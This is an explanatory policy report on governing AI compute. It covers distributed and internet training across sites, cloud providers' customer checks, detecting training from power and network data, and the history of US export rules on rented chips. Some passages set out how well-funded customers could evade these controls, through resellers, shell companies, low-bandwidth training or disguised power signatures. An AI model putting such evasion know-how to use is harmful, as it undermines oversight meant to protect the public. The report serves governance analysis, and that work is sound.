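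Whether 0.7 seconds is long depends on how much computing the servers do between exchanges. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. If the servers process 4 million tokens per step and reach 40 percent of their peak speed, the computation takes

6 × 70 billion × 4 million ÷ (512 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 8.3 seconds.

| Bandwidth per server | Time for one exchange | Share of time the chips spend computing |
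|---|---|---|
| 3,200 gigabits per second | 0.7 seconds | 92% |
| 300 gigabits per second | 7.5 seconds | 53% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 22 seconds | 27% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 37 minutes | 0.4% |

At 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good home connection, a training run that takes a month on the fast network would take about 20 years. At 300 gigabits per second, the speed of AWS's ordinary network for its B300 servers, it would take less than two months. Ordinary connections inside a modern data center therefore slow training much less than connections between distant sites do.

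The example leaves out several techniques that would speed up the exchange. Training software can compress gradients and start sending some while it is still computing others. Some of Nvidia's switches can add up the gradients, which roughly halves the data each server has to send.

Other omissions make the example too optimistic. Networks rarely reach their advertised speed, and one slow server delays all the rest. A model of this size also needs about 1,120 gigabytes of memory during ordinary training, at 16 bytes per parameter, but the eight H100s in a server have only 640. The customer would have to split each copy of the model across servers (sharding), which adds traffic within every step. If the customer divides a model into successive stages across distant regions, slow links can make training up to 24 times longer than inside one cluster, according to *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient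 Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training*.

### Training with rare synchronization

The example also assumes that the servers synchronize after every step. At Google DeepMind, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, tested a method in which they do so far less often. Several groups of chips, which may be at different sites, start from identical copies of a model. Each trains its copy on its own data for H steps and then calculates how far the parameters have moved. For M sites, the average change is

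(1 ÷ M) × the sum over all sites of (parameters before the H steps − parameters after them).

A second update rule applies this average to the shared model, also taking into account the direction of earlier changes. All the sites then continue training from the updated model. With eight groups, the method performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

In the 70-billion-parameter example, synchronizing every 500 steps would give the chips 69 minutes of computing between exchanges. Each exchange at 1 gigabit per second would still take 37 minutes, but the chips would spend 65 percent of their time computing instead of 0.4 percent. If the servers also sent 4 bits per number instead of 16, that share would rise to 88 percent. A slow connection therefore no longer rules out training, provided the model still learns well.

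The evidence on learning is less favorable than the first result suggested. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, uses later measurements from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times the computation of a single cluster. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and nobody has published a run anywhere near that size.

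Developers have since used methods of this kind on larger models. The table covers four runs, using figures from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) and *Agora* (2026).

| Run | Parameters | Where the chips were | Bandwidth | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers on three continents | Internet connections | Chips computed about 82% of the time |
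| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at a time, most with eight B200s | 0.5 gigabits per second down, 0.11 up | Chips computed about 94.5% of the time |
| Google DeepMind's test (2026) | 12 billion | Four US regions | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronization |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs | Internet connections | 63% of the efficiency of a central H100 cluster |

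The first two percentages exclude any loss of learning, so a chip can compute 94.5 percent of the time and still produce a worse model than one in a conventional cluster.

Covenant-72B is the strongest published evidence that internet training can produce a large, competent model. Participants each trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6 percent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster on nearly twice as much text. But Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

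The bandwidth figures for Covenant-72B are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. With the compression settings Lidin and colleagues describe, each participant's update is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading that at 0.11 gigabits per second would take more than two minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 others at 0.5 gigabits per second would take about ten minutes. The numbers roughly fit if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs instead of to the whole server. In that case, each participant needed about 4 gigabits per second, which is similar to Google DeepMind's test and well beyond an ordinary home connection.

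Some larger or comparable runs offer weaker evidence. Nous Research trained a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience over the internet, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about what random guessing would give. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the run mainly as proof that such training is possible. 0G Labs, a blockchain company, claims to have trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit connections in July 2025, but the parameter count alone is little evidence of how much the model learned. According to MPost's *0G Labs Reports 107B Decentralized AI Breakthrough* (2026), the company had begun retraining the model in public and promised to release the new version and its test results afterward.

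Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo goes further by letting sites continue without waiting for one another. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, combines them and sends back the result. In a simulation of eight data centers, ordinary training needed 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84. In tests with real chips, models trained the two ways had nearly the same average accuracy, 64.4 and 64.1 percent. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) reports comparable results for models of up to 9 billion parameters. The team mainly aimed to keep training going when chips fail, and tested this largely with simulated failures.

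Training can produce a worse model if sites never wait for each other. The team tested this on eight groups of chips of differing speeds. When the central program combined updates as soon as a single group was ready, average accuracy on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 percent. Adding a short wait so that more groups could contribute each time raised it to 37.0 percent. In another comparison, *GeoMesh* (2026) found that an earlier method without synchronized updates gave 11.7 percent worse perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, after training on the same amount of data.

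### How much of the gate remains

DiLoCo reduces traffic between sites, but each site still needs fast links among its own chips. In its usual form, every site also has to hold a complete copy of the model. Training a trillion-parameter model takes the memory of 200 H100s, so a customer with eight H100s in each of 25 cities couldn't train one this way. The Pluralis-8B run avoided that requirement by giving each participant only one stage of the model. Its participants had to exchange data throughout training, and *Agora* describes how that traffic was heavily compressed to fit through home connections.

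Newer hardware makes the memory requirement easier to meet. One Vera Rubin rack has about 20,700 gigabytes of GPU memory, more than the trillion-parameter model needs. By Nvidia's specifications, its 72 GPUs have an aggregate TPP of about 10.1 million, below the 12 million threshold of the November 2026 export rule. At 40 percent of its peak speed, the rack would still need more than six years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a customer would need many racks to train the model in a useful time.

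So far, internet training has also been small. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations (six per parameter per token), roughly a seventh of what a customer could perform by reserving 512 H100s from AWS for the maximum of 182 days. Its 20 participants had about 160 B200s in total, for a combined TPP of about 5.8 million. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models of the time. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and the largest conventional runs about fivefold, so internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held.

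Epoch AI doubts that they will meet this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips. That reason applies less to a rich company that rents large clusters in several countries, because it would already have the chips. It could also use far fewer, larger sites than a volunteer network, which would limit the loss of learning. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) similarly distinguishes large cloud companies that train across their own data centers from communities that pool chips over the internet.

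Large AI companies already train models across multiple sites. Google has disclosed that it used several data centers for Gemini, according to *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* also lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as trained on more than one cluster. Transformer notes that outsiders don't know how many sites Google used for the first Gemini or how far apart they were, so the example doesn't show that distance no longer matters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* nevertheless rejects the conventional view that large training runs need one contiguous site.

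A provider that owns the connections between sites decides which customers can use them. The November 2026 rule counts linked data centers together. Training that needs only a few gigabits per second is harder to control. Douillard says existing internet connections between data centers can supply that much without new infrastructure. If a customer rents from two providers, neither controls the whole connection, and they may not know their servers are working on the same model.

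The network therefore strongly restricts conventional training on scattered chips, and it keeps customers from turning many small rentals into the equivalent of one large cluster. For a customer with several substantial clusters, it probably adds a moderate amount of computation and engineering work. How much it would add for the biggest models is unknown, because the published tests used far smaller ones.

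### Work that needs no large cluster

Much of the work AI companies do with their chips doesn't depend on the provider's network between servers. Serving a model requires fast links only among the chips that hold one copy of it, and newer servers can hold larger models. An AWS server with eight B300s has 2,144 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model that would fill 25 H100s across four servers. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two leaves more room for users' requests. AWS advertises the larger memory as a way to keep big models within a single NVLink network.

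Splitting one copy of a model over the internet is possible but slow. Petals, a volunteer project, spreads a model's parts over many people's GPUs and generates up to six tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. That is fast enough for one person to chat with it, but a commercial service would do better to rent complete servers.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, also tolerates slow links. Developers use it after the initial training, for instance to improve a model's reasoning. Many copies of the model generate attempts, an automatic check scores them, and a separate group of chips uses the scores to update the model. Only this last group needs to be a tight cluster. The copies can keep generating attempts with a version a few updates old while new parameters reach them over a slow link.

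INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project by the company Prime Intellect, used this arrangement to improve a 32-billion-parameter model using more than 800 machines. Epoch AI reports that the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those doing the training. About 80 percent of the computation therefore needed no fast connection to the rest. Prime Intellect ran a larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting, so developers who can get a large cluster may still prefer one.

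*TensorHub* (2026) measured the delay for a smaller, 9-billion-parameter model. Sixteen GPUs in one data center did the training, and eight in another generated attempts. Each of those eight GPUs waited 7.8 seconds of a 68-second step for the new parameters to arrive over an ordinary connection. The step fell to 60 seconds when one copy of the model fetched the parameters from the distant site and passed them to neighboring copies over a fast local network.

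As developers spend more of their computing power on reinforcement learning, limits on large linked clusters will cover a smaller share of the computing that goes into a model. A customer could rent servers in several countries to generate the model's attempts at tasks, then send those attempts to a training cluster elsewhere, possibly one it owns. The provider of those servers would see machines running copies of a finished model and producing text, much as they would for a chatbot company. The layout of its network wouldn't show where the text went or how the customer used it.

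## What providers learn about their customers and workloads

Providers know how much computing a customer uses because they charge for it. They usually know less about who owns the customer, and very little about what the customer does with the chips. Enforcing an export control that bans renting to certain companies requires knowing who owns the customer. A limit on cluster size requires a count of chips, and a limit on training requires some idea of what the chips are doing.

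### Names and owners

Heim and colleagues read providers' privacy policies and conducted six interviews with large and small providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers typically collect names, billing addresses, bank and card details, tax numbers and government-issued identification. Providers also log each customer's IP address, time zone, language and device type. They need this information to send bills, catch fraud and market new services.

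Customers can fake much of the information providers collect, and even genuine information may not show what an export control depends on, such as who controls the customer. A fraud check establishes whether the person using a credit card is entitled to use it. Finding out who controls a company requires searching company registers and sometimes hiring an investigator. Banks do this for their riskiest customers and may commission intelligence reports on the owners. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers may need similar methods when a well-funded customer is hiding its identity.

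In 2023, no US rule required cloud providers to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). Egan and Heim proposed that the government require know-your-customer (KYC) checks on the identity, ownership and intended use of customers who rent the most computing power.

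### How the KYC scheme would work

The government would first set a threshold, measured in total operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the computation used to train GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Two months later, in their comment to BIS, they backed the executive order's higher figure of 10²⁶. They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

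A provider learns a customer's total computing use only as the chips run, so if it waits until the customer reaches the threshold, it will check too late. Egan and Heim propose that providers check any customer who signs a contract for enough computing to pass the threshold. For customers who rent gradually, they suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. The provider would cut off access if a customer reached the threshold without passing the checks.

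To check a customer, the provider collects proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers. It also identifies each beneficial owner, meaning a person who owns at least 25 percent of the company or exercises substantial control over it. It records each owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and identification number. The provider compares the customer's answers with government registers and asks in general terms what the chips are for.

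Next, the provider compares the customer with a high-risk profile that the government supplies. Warning signs could include being on the Entity List, directors with ties to a country of concern, funding from unclear sources, or large data transfers to such a country. The provider reports matches to the government. It also records which customers it accepted and refused, and keeps watching for changes, such as signs that a customer who planned to serve a model is training one instead.

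Egan and Heim would have the government set the rules on when providers must refuse service. They recommended that it require a license to provide above-threshold computing to companies on the Entity List, have the power to order providers to pause or stop service, and fine those that deliberately disobey.

Customer checks for cloud providers are modeled on banking rules, whose history also shows how such checks can fail. Between 1972 and 1985, US regulators did not enforce banks' duty to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, reports rose sharply, but more customers evaded reporting by splitting their deposits to stay below the $10,000 limit, a practice called structuring.

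An AI developer could also spread its work across providers. To detect this, the providers would have to compare customer lists, which US antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. But the method finds only matching entries, so it would miss a developer that used a different shell company with each provider, unless the providers had already traced those companies to the same owner.

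The scheme also assumes that very large customers have to talk to salespeople. Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that anyone wanting more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate, but an established AWS customer can now reserve 2,048 from a web page. The assumption still holds for the higher threshold, because 2,048 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak would take almost four years to reach 10²⁶ operations. However, a customer with 2,048 B200s would pass the compute used to train GPT-4 in about four months, and a provider that relied on its sales staff to spot such customers would miss this one.

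### Resellers and subsidiaries

A know-your-customer (KYC) check starts with the company that signs the contract, which may not be the one using the chips. Suppose a US provider rents a cluster to a reseller in Malaysia, which rents it to a company in Singapore with a parent in Beijing. The US provider can measure power and network traffic but knows only the Malaysian reseller as its customer. The reseller knows about the Singapore company but may have no access to the switches or power meters. Neither learns about the parent unless someone asks who owns the Singapore company.

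Egan and Heim's scheme would have providers investigate the companies a customer sublets to. A reseller has a commercial reason to resist, because the provider could then approach the reseller's customers directly. If the reseller does the checks instead, the provider has to trust or audit them.

A foreign subsidiary is difficult to screen because its documents can all be genuine. It may have a real office, local directors and a bank account in Singapore. The usual definition of a beneficial owner also fits export controls poorly, because it covers only individuals, while BIS asks where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A large listed company may have no shareholder who reaches the definition's 25 percent threshold. The provider therefore has to trace parent companies as well as individuals. It also has to add up the chips that related subsidiaries rent through separate accounts.

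Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to AI companies that run their own data centers, so that these companies couldn't avoid the rules by calling their computing internal use. Because such a company would be checking itself, the government would have to rely more on its own inspections.

### What the bill shows

Heim and colleagues call the measurement of a customer's computing "compute accounting" and describe two ways to do it. The simpler one applies the formula for training compute to billing records, with an assumed share of peak speed. For 8,000 H100s over 90 days, at 40 percent, this gives

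8,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

A customer would find it very difficult to falsify this figure, because the provider assigned the servers and timed their use. The 40 percent is uncertain, but the customer could have performed at most 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which assumes the chips ran at full speed.

The other approach uses measurements from the hardware, such as counts of the instructions each chip carries out or of the data moving to and from its memory. These reflect the computing actually done more closely, but the provider needs suitable monitoring tools on the server. The provider can also estimate use from power consumption if it has calibrated the estimate for that type of chip.

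Neither method shows how the customer divided its computing. The customer could have used the 8,000 chips to train one model, train ten smaller ones or answer users' questions. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the final training run. A customer that used 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in total may therefore have used about 0.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ of them for a model's final training run.

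Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total. If a developer splits its training evenly between two providers, the total at each may stay below the threshold. The rate would still be unusually high, because finishing 10²⁶ operations within 60 days takes at least 48,000 H100s by Heim and Egan's calculation. At the $5 per GPU-hour they assumed in 2023, this would cost about $350 million.

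A provider can do the basic calculation for a limit on aggregate TPP, such as the threshold in the November 2026 rule, before the customer runs anything. It knows how many chips of each type it has agreed to rent out and can look up their TPP.

### Telling training from inference

A provider can't tell from chip-hours alone whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one (inference), because both can occupy thousands of chips for months. Heim and Egan proposed looking at network traffic too. During training, large numbers of chips exchange data in a repeated pattern and send little outside the cluster. A cluster that serves a chatbot sends a constant stream of answers to many internet addresses and is often less busy at night. Heim and Egan inferred these signs from how the systems work and did not measure how reliably they distinguish training from inference.

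Training and inference also use power differently. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a steady load when measured by the hour, with thousands of chips running near their rated power for days or months. But a facility's power use can fall from nearly full to 20 or 25 percent within seconds when many chips go idle together. Power use during inference fluctuates more randomly.

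Three studies tested such differences. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from sensors built into GPUs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around a GPU's power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the electricity supply to a whole data center. The table gives their results for operators who did not disguise their work.

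| Study | Signal | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, with up to eight GPUs in a run | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from everything else |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cables, 10 million times a second | 930 five-second recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
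| Kimpson and colleagues | Power use of a data center, at least twice a second | Simulated five-minute observations | At least 96% of training detected, with false alarms in 1% of observations without it |

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. If a provider checked 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were training runs, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 303, so about three out of four flags would be mistakes. In 2024, Heim and colleagues warned that an earlier classifier's 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake could lead to a report to the government. A provider can reduce false alarms by examining only large clusters and combining readings from many chips over several days.

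The same classifier has to work on hardware its designers have not tested. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on one data-center GPU and tried it on another, accuracy stayed above 90 percent. But versions trained on consumer GPUs often scored below 50 percent on data-center GPUs, which is worse than chance. A provider would have to retest the classifier whenever it installed a new generation of chips. None of the runs in the study came close to using thousands of GPUs, as large clusters do.

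Gargiulo and Kulp found that training is easiest to recognize at the end of each step, when the GPU updates the model's parameters. The update depends mainly on memory speed, so the GPU briefly draws less power. Inference has no such update. Their classifier also recognized training on models it had not seen, but all the models were small enough for one GPU, with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

Kimpson and colleagues tried to detect large-scale training from a rhythm in power use. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips compute and then exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls together across the cluster. The timing drifts as parts overheat or slow down, so the researchers followed it with a tracking method also used in sonar. They tested this on a simulated data center that devoted 90 percent of its computing power to one main job. In a cloud building that many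 customers share, a provider would probably have to meter individual racks. Other machines with a similar cycle would also cause false alarms.

One false alarm per hundred five-minute observations adds up to about three a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined a full day of observations, which cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent per run.

All three teams tried to disguise training, and the best disguises noticeably reduced detection. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, training the classifier on examples of disguised work recovered much of the loss. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, a day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise. Small-scale training with that disguise needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. A startup would struggle to pay for the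 extra computing, but a developer with government backing might be able to afford it.

Power readings are promising evidence about conventional training, though nobody has published a test on a real frontier-size cluster. They may also become less useful as AI development changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that rules may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference, partly because more of a model's ability comes from computation it does while answering. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem, because a classifier could correctly label the servers that generate a model's attempts as doing inference even though they are part of a training run.

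### Bare metal, encryption and privacy

A provider can't always trust the readings from the sensors inside a GPU. On a bare-metal server, the customer may be able to interfere with the software that reports them, and Gargiulo and Kulp note that someone who controls the software can invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. The provider still has data from its billing records, its network switches and any power meters outside the server.

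Some customers also use confidential computing, which H100s support. The processor keeps code and data encrypted or isolated so that the provider can't read them. This hides the model and its training data, but the provider still knows how many chips the customer rents and can measure their power use and the volume and timing of their network traffic.

Confidential computing may also help a customer prove to its provider which program it ran, because the hardware can sign a statement about that program. Such a statement could confirm, for example, that a developer carried out a required safety test. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that developers had not fully validated such uses in commercial systems.

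Customers have good reasons to object to closer monitoring. Providers generally promise not to look at customers' data without permission, except to maintain the service or obey the law. Some providers also compete with the customers they would be watching. Tim Fist, then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, raised this problem in an analysis published in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024), asking whether a French AI lab would want its American cloud provider to track what models it was developing.

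Egan and Heim argue that a provider already knows the chip-hours and cluster type from the order and doesn't need to see any code or data. Their scheme would also cover a few large companies rather than millions of people. These points address privacy concerns well for identity checks and usage totals, but less well for detailed measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals from hardware to recover a model's structure and parameters. A provider that only wants to detect training could limit this risk by measuring power a few times a second instead of millions of times, though detection would be somewhat slower and less reliable.

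### Four jobs for a provider

Heim and colleagues propose that providers help regulate AI by acting as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. The table compares these roles with what a provider can see and control.

| Role | What a provider can do now | What it can't do, or needs new tools for |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guard buildings, update firmware and keep customers' machines separate | Reliably stop skilled state-backed hackers, or fix weak security on the customer's side |
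| Record keeper | Save account details, chip-hours and dates | Know what the customer rents elsewhere |
| Verifier | Check identity, add up computing and look for signs of training | Confirm which data or model the customer used without access to its code |
| Enforcer | Suspend an account or reduce the number of chips | Block one model while leaving the customer's other work alone |

Record keeping is the easiest measure because providers already do most of it. The records can help even if nobody examines them at the time. If an unexpectedly capable model appears, investigators can check the records for who rented enough chips to train it.

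Security matters to export controls because someone who steals a trained model doesn't need the cluster that produced it. Heim and colleagues judged that large providers could protect customers against opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not against the best-funded ones.

A provider can count chips almost perfectly and, with effort, identify who owns most of its customers. It can make an educated guess about whether a customer is training a model. But it normally can't see what type of data a customer trains on, so it normally couldn't check compliance with a rule that depended on that.

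### The rule Commerce proposed in 2024

The US government first tried to impose identity checks on cloud customers because foreign hackers had used rented US servers. In January 2021, President Trump's Executive Order 13984 directed the Commerce Department to require the checks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a requirement to report large AI training runs by foreign customers. On 29 January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to carry out the first order and parts of the second, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

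The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have required US providers to set up a customer identification program to verify foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* notes that providers and resellers would have had to certify their compliance every year. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) adds that these duties would have applied in addition to export controls and sanctions.

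A provider would also have had to report, within 15 days, any transaction it knew could let a foreign customer train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have covered the customer, the amount of computing, the expected dates and the security of the model. Fist criticized the definition of a reportable model, which mentioned at least tens of billions of parameters but set no threshold for computing. Providers can calculate the amount of computing from a customer's bill, but customers normally keep the number of parameters secret.

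The proposal would have let Commerce order providers to cut off or restrict a foreign customer with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or everyone in a country where many people used US cloud services for such activity. Providers would have had 180 days to comply, long enough for a developer to finish a 60-day training run. Heim and colleagues observed that the government would still have had no explicit power to make providers stop a foreign customer from training a model merely because someone might misuse it later.

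Industry objected mainly to the breadth of the identity checks. The definition of an IaaS product covered processing, storage and networks, including free trials, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024). Slack, Duffy and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick called the requirements potentially burdensome in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. They noted that the definition included services such as content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to users. A company could therefore have had to verify customers who never used AI chips.

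The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president, had already criticized such broad checks in 2023. According to Heim and colleagues, the committee argued that they would do little against cyber threats, intrude on privacy and make US providers less competitive. Fist also doubted that checks would work on the customers who matter most, because anyone who can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for false documents and shell companies. Limiting checks to large clusters would avoid much of the burden but would still require investigators who can detect such deception.

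The proposal seems to have stalled. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks rested on Executive Order 13984, so the revocation did not by itself end them. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have finalized it since. Providers now have a separate reason to investigate who owns their largest customers, because the November 2026 export rule requires a license for some rentals.

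### Cutting a customer off

Unlike a chip seller, a cloud provider can disable a customer's account and shut down its servers. Heim and colleagues describe this as technically easy and already common. The provider can also take milder steps, such as reducing the number of chips the customer can use while it investigates.

Microsoft used this power in September 2025, when it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. *The Guardian* had reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft said it had found supporting evidence in its own business records, including records of storage use, without looking at the ministry's data.

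The case shows that a provider can act against a powerful customer without reading its files, although journalists supplied the first evidence. The customer was a military unit using cloud services, not an AI developer renting a training cluster. It is unclear whether any provider has cut off a developer's access to a large cluster for security reasons.

A provider would have to suspend such a cluster before the customer copied its work elsewhere. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the customer could download the 2,000 gigabytes of a finished trillion-parameter model in 27 minutes. Downloading the 16,000 gigabytes needed to resume training on another cluster would take about three and a half hours. Developers save copies throughout a run in case hardware fails, so a customer that expected to be suspended could keep a recent copy somewhere the provider doesn't control. Suspension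 would still deny the customer the remaining weeks of computing, so it is most effective early in a training run.

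## Rented chips under US export rules before November 2026

A Malaysian company that rented a thousand Nvidia GPUs to a Chinese AI developer in 2025 usually needed no US license. BIS treated the rental as a service, and kept that position for more than 17 years while it tightened the rules on the chips themselves. As a result, Chinese companies rented clusters that they could not have bought.

### A service, not an export

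In October 2008, a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to cloud computing. The company said that its customers sent in data and ran programs on pools of machines, and that it did not see what they were running. BIS answered on 13 January 2009 that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR".

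BIS concluded that because the service fell outside the EAR, a provider was "not required to inquire about the nationality of the customer". It also concluded that a provider normally did not become an exporter when a customer took away the results of its computing. A customer abroad could not be the exporter either, because the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States. By that reasoning, a company in Shanghai could train an AI model on a US cluster and download it without anyone being the exporter.

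The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) read BIS's early opinions on cloud computing as placing the burden of compliance on users instead of providers, though that burden was light for users outside the United States.

US persons still could not knowingly assist certain weapons programs. Knowing includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a provider could not excuse itself by avoiding certainty. But a provider with no duty to ask about its customers would seldom learn enough to have that awareness.

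Another of BIS's answers shows that it could restrict the remote use of a particular machine. An exception called APP let exporters send some computers abroad without a license, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS decided that this condition still applied if a computer's owner used it to sell computing services. It waived the condition only where customers' work moved among so many machines that nobody could tell who was using which. That reason for a waiver would not apply to a modern AI cluster, where the provider assigns particular servers to one customer for months.

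BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) confirmed that there is "no export of software" when a customer uses software on a US server without downloading it. This applied even if the customer was a foreign government that would have needed a license to receive the same program.

These opinions were letters to individual companies, and BIS warned in the 2009 letter that different facts could lead to different obligations. The facts were different by 2022, when customers were renting whole GPU servers and installing their own software. BIS could have withdrawn the 2009 opinion or limited it to the kind of service the company had described, but it did neither when it began restricting AI chips.

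### What the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 left open

The measures BIS (2022) listed in October 2022 all concerned goods and how buyers used them. BIS added advanced chips and computers containing them to its control list, required licenses for "items destined for supercomputer and semiconductor end use in China", and extended its controls to more products made abroad. Renting out a chip in a third country involved no new shipment, so these controls did not cover it.

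In 2023, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) looked for a way to restrict renting under existing regulations. The controls on items, end uses and end users applied only when a physical good, software or technology changed hands, so only the controls on US persons could apply to renting. US persons are US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, US companies, and anyone inside the United States. BIS could arguably have forbidden US persons to use advanced chips to provide services to customers in China.

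CSET advised against doing so at the time. Separately established foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies do not count as US persons, and a foreign provider could have avoided the control by keeping Americans off its China sales team. A provider would also have been liable only if it knew it was serving a restricted customer, and no rule required it to find out. CSET added that other countries had no equivalent controls, so US companies would lose business to foreign rivals.

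CSET's examples included a data center in Virginia owned by a Chinese cloud company. The 2022 rule did not stop the company from buying the most advanced chips for it, because the chips would stay in the United States. In a comment on the 2023 rule, CSET judged that the new headquarters test had dealt with the most worrying route, Chinese cloud companies' own data centers outside China.

The rules were looser for data centers with non-Chinese owners. The 2023 rule required a license to ship advanced chips to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from some close US partners. These groups covered China and Russia, much of the Middle East and Central Asia, and a few countries in Southeast Asia such as Vietnam. They did not include Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Japan, so a company from one of those five countries could buy Nvidia's best chips without a license, install them there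 and rent them to a Chinese customer.

BIS knew about the gap. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) notes that the new rule put no restrictions on IaaS providers, but that BIS requested comments on whether to add them. BIS asked "what additional regulations or other requirements may be warranted" for customers who rent computing to develop large AI models with dangerous capabilities. It also asked providers how they would recognize such a customer.

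In a related question in the same document, BIS considered exempting chips from the controls if they came in sealed groups of up to, for example, 256 that could exchange no more than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside. It wanted to allow small and medium training runs but prevent buyers from combining the groups into a large cluster. That speed is about twice what each participant in the Covenant-72B internet training run seems to have needed. The limit would have obstructed conventional training across groups, but probably not the methods that developers have tested since.

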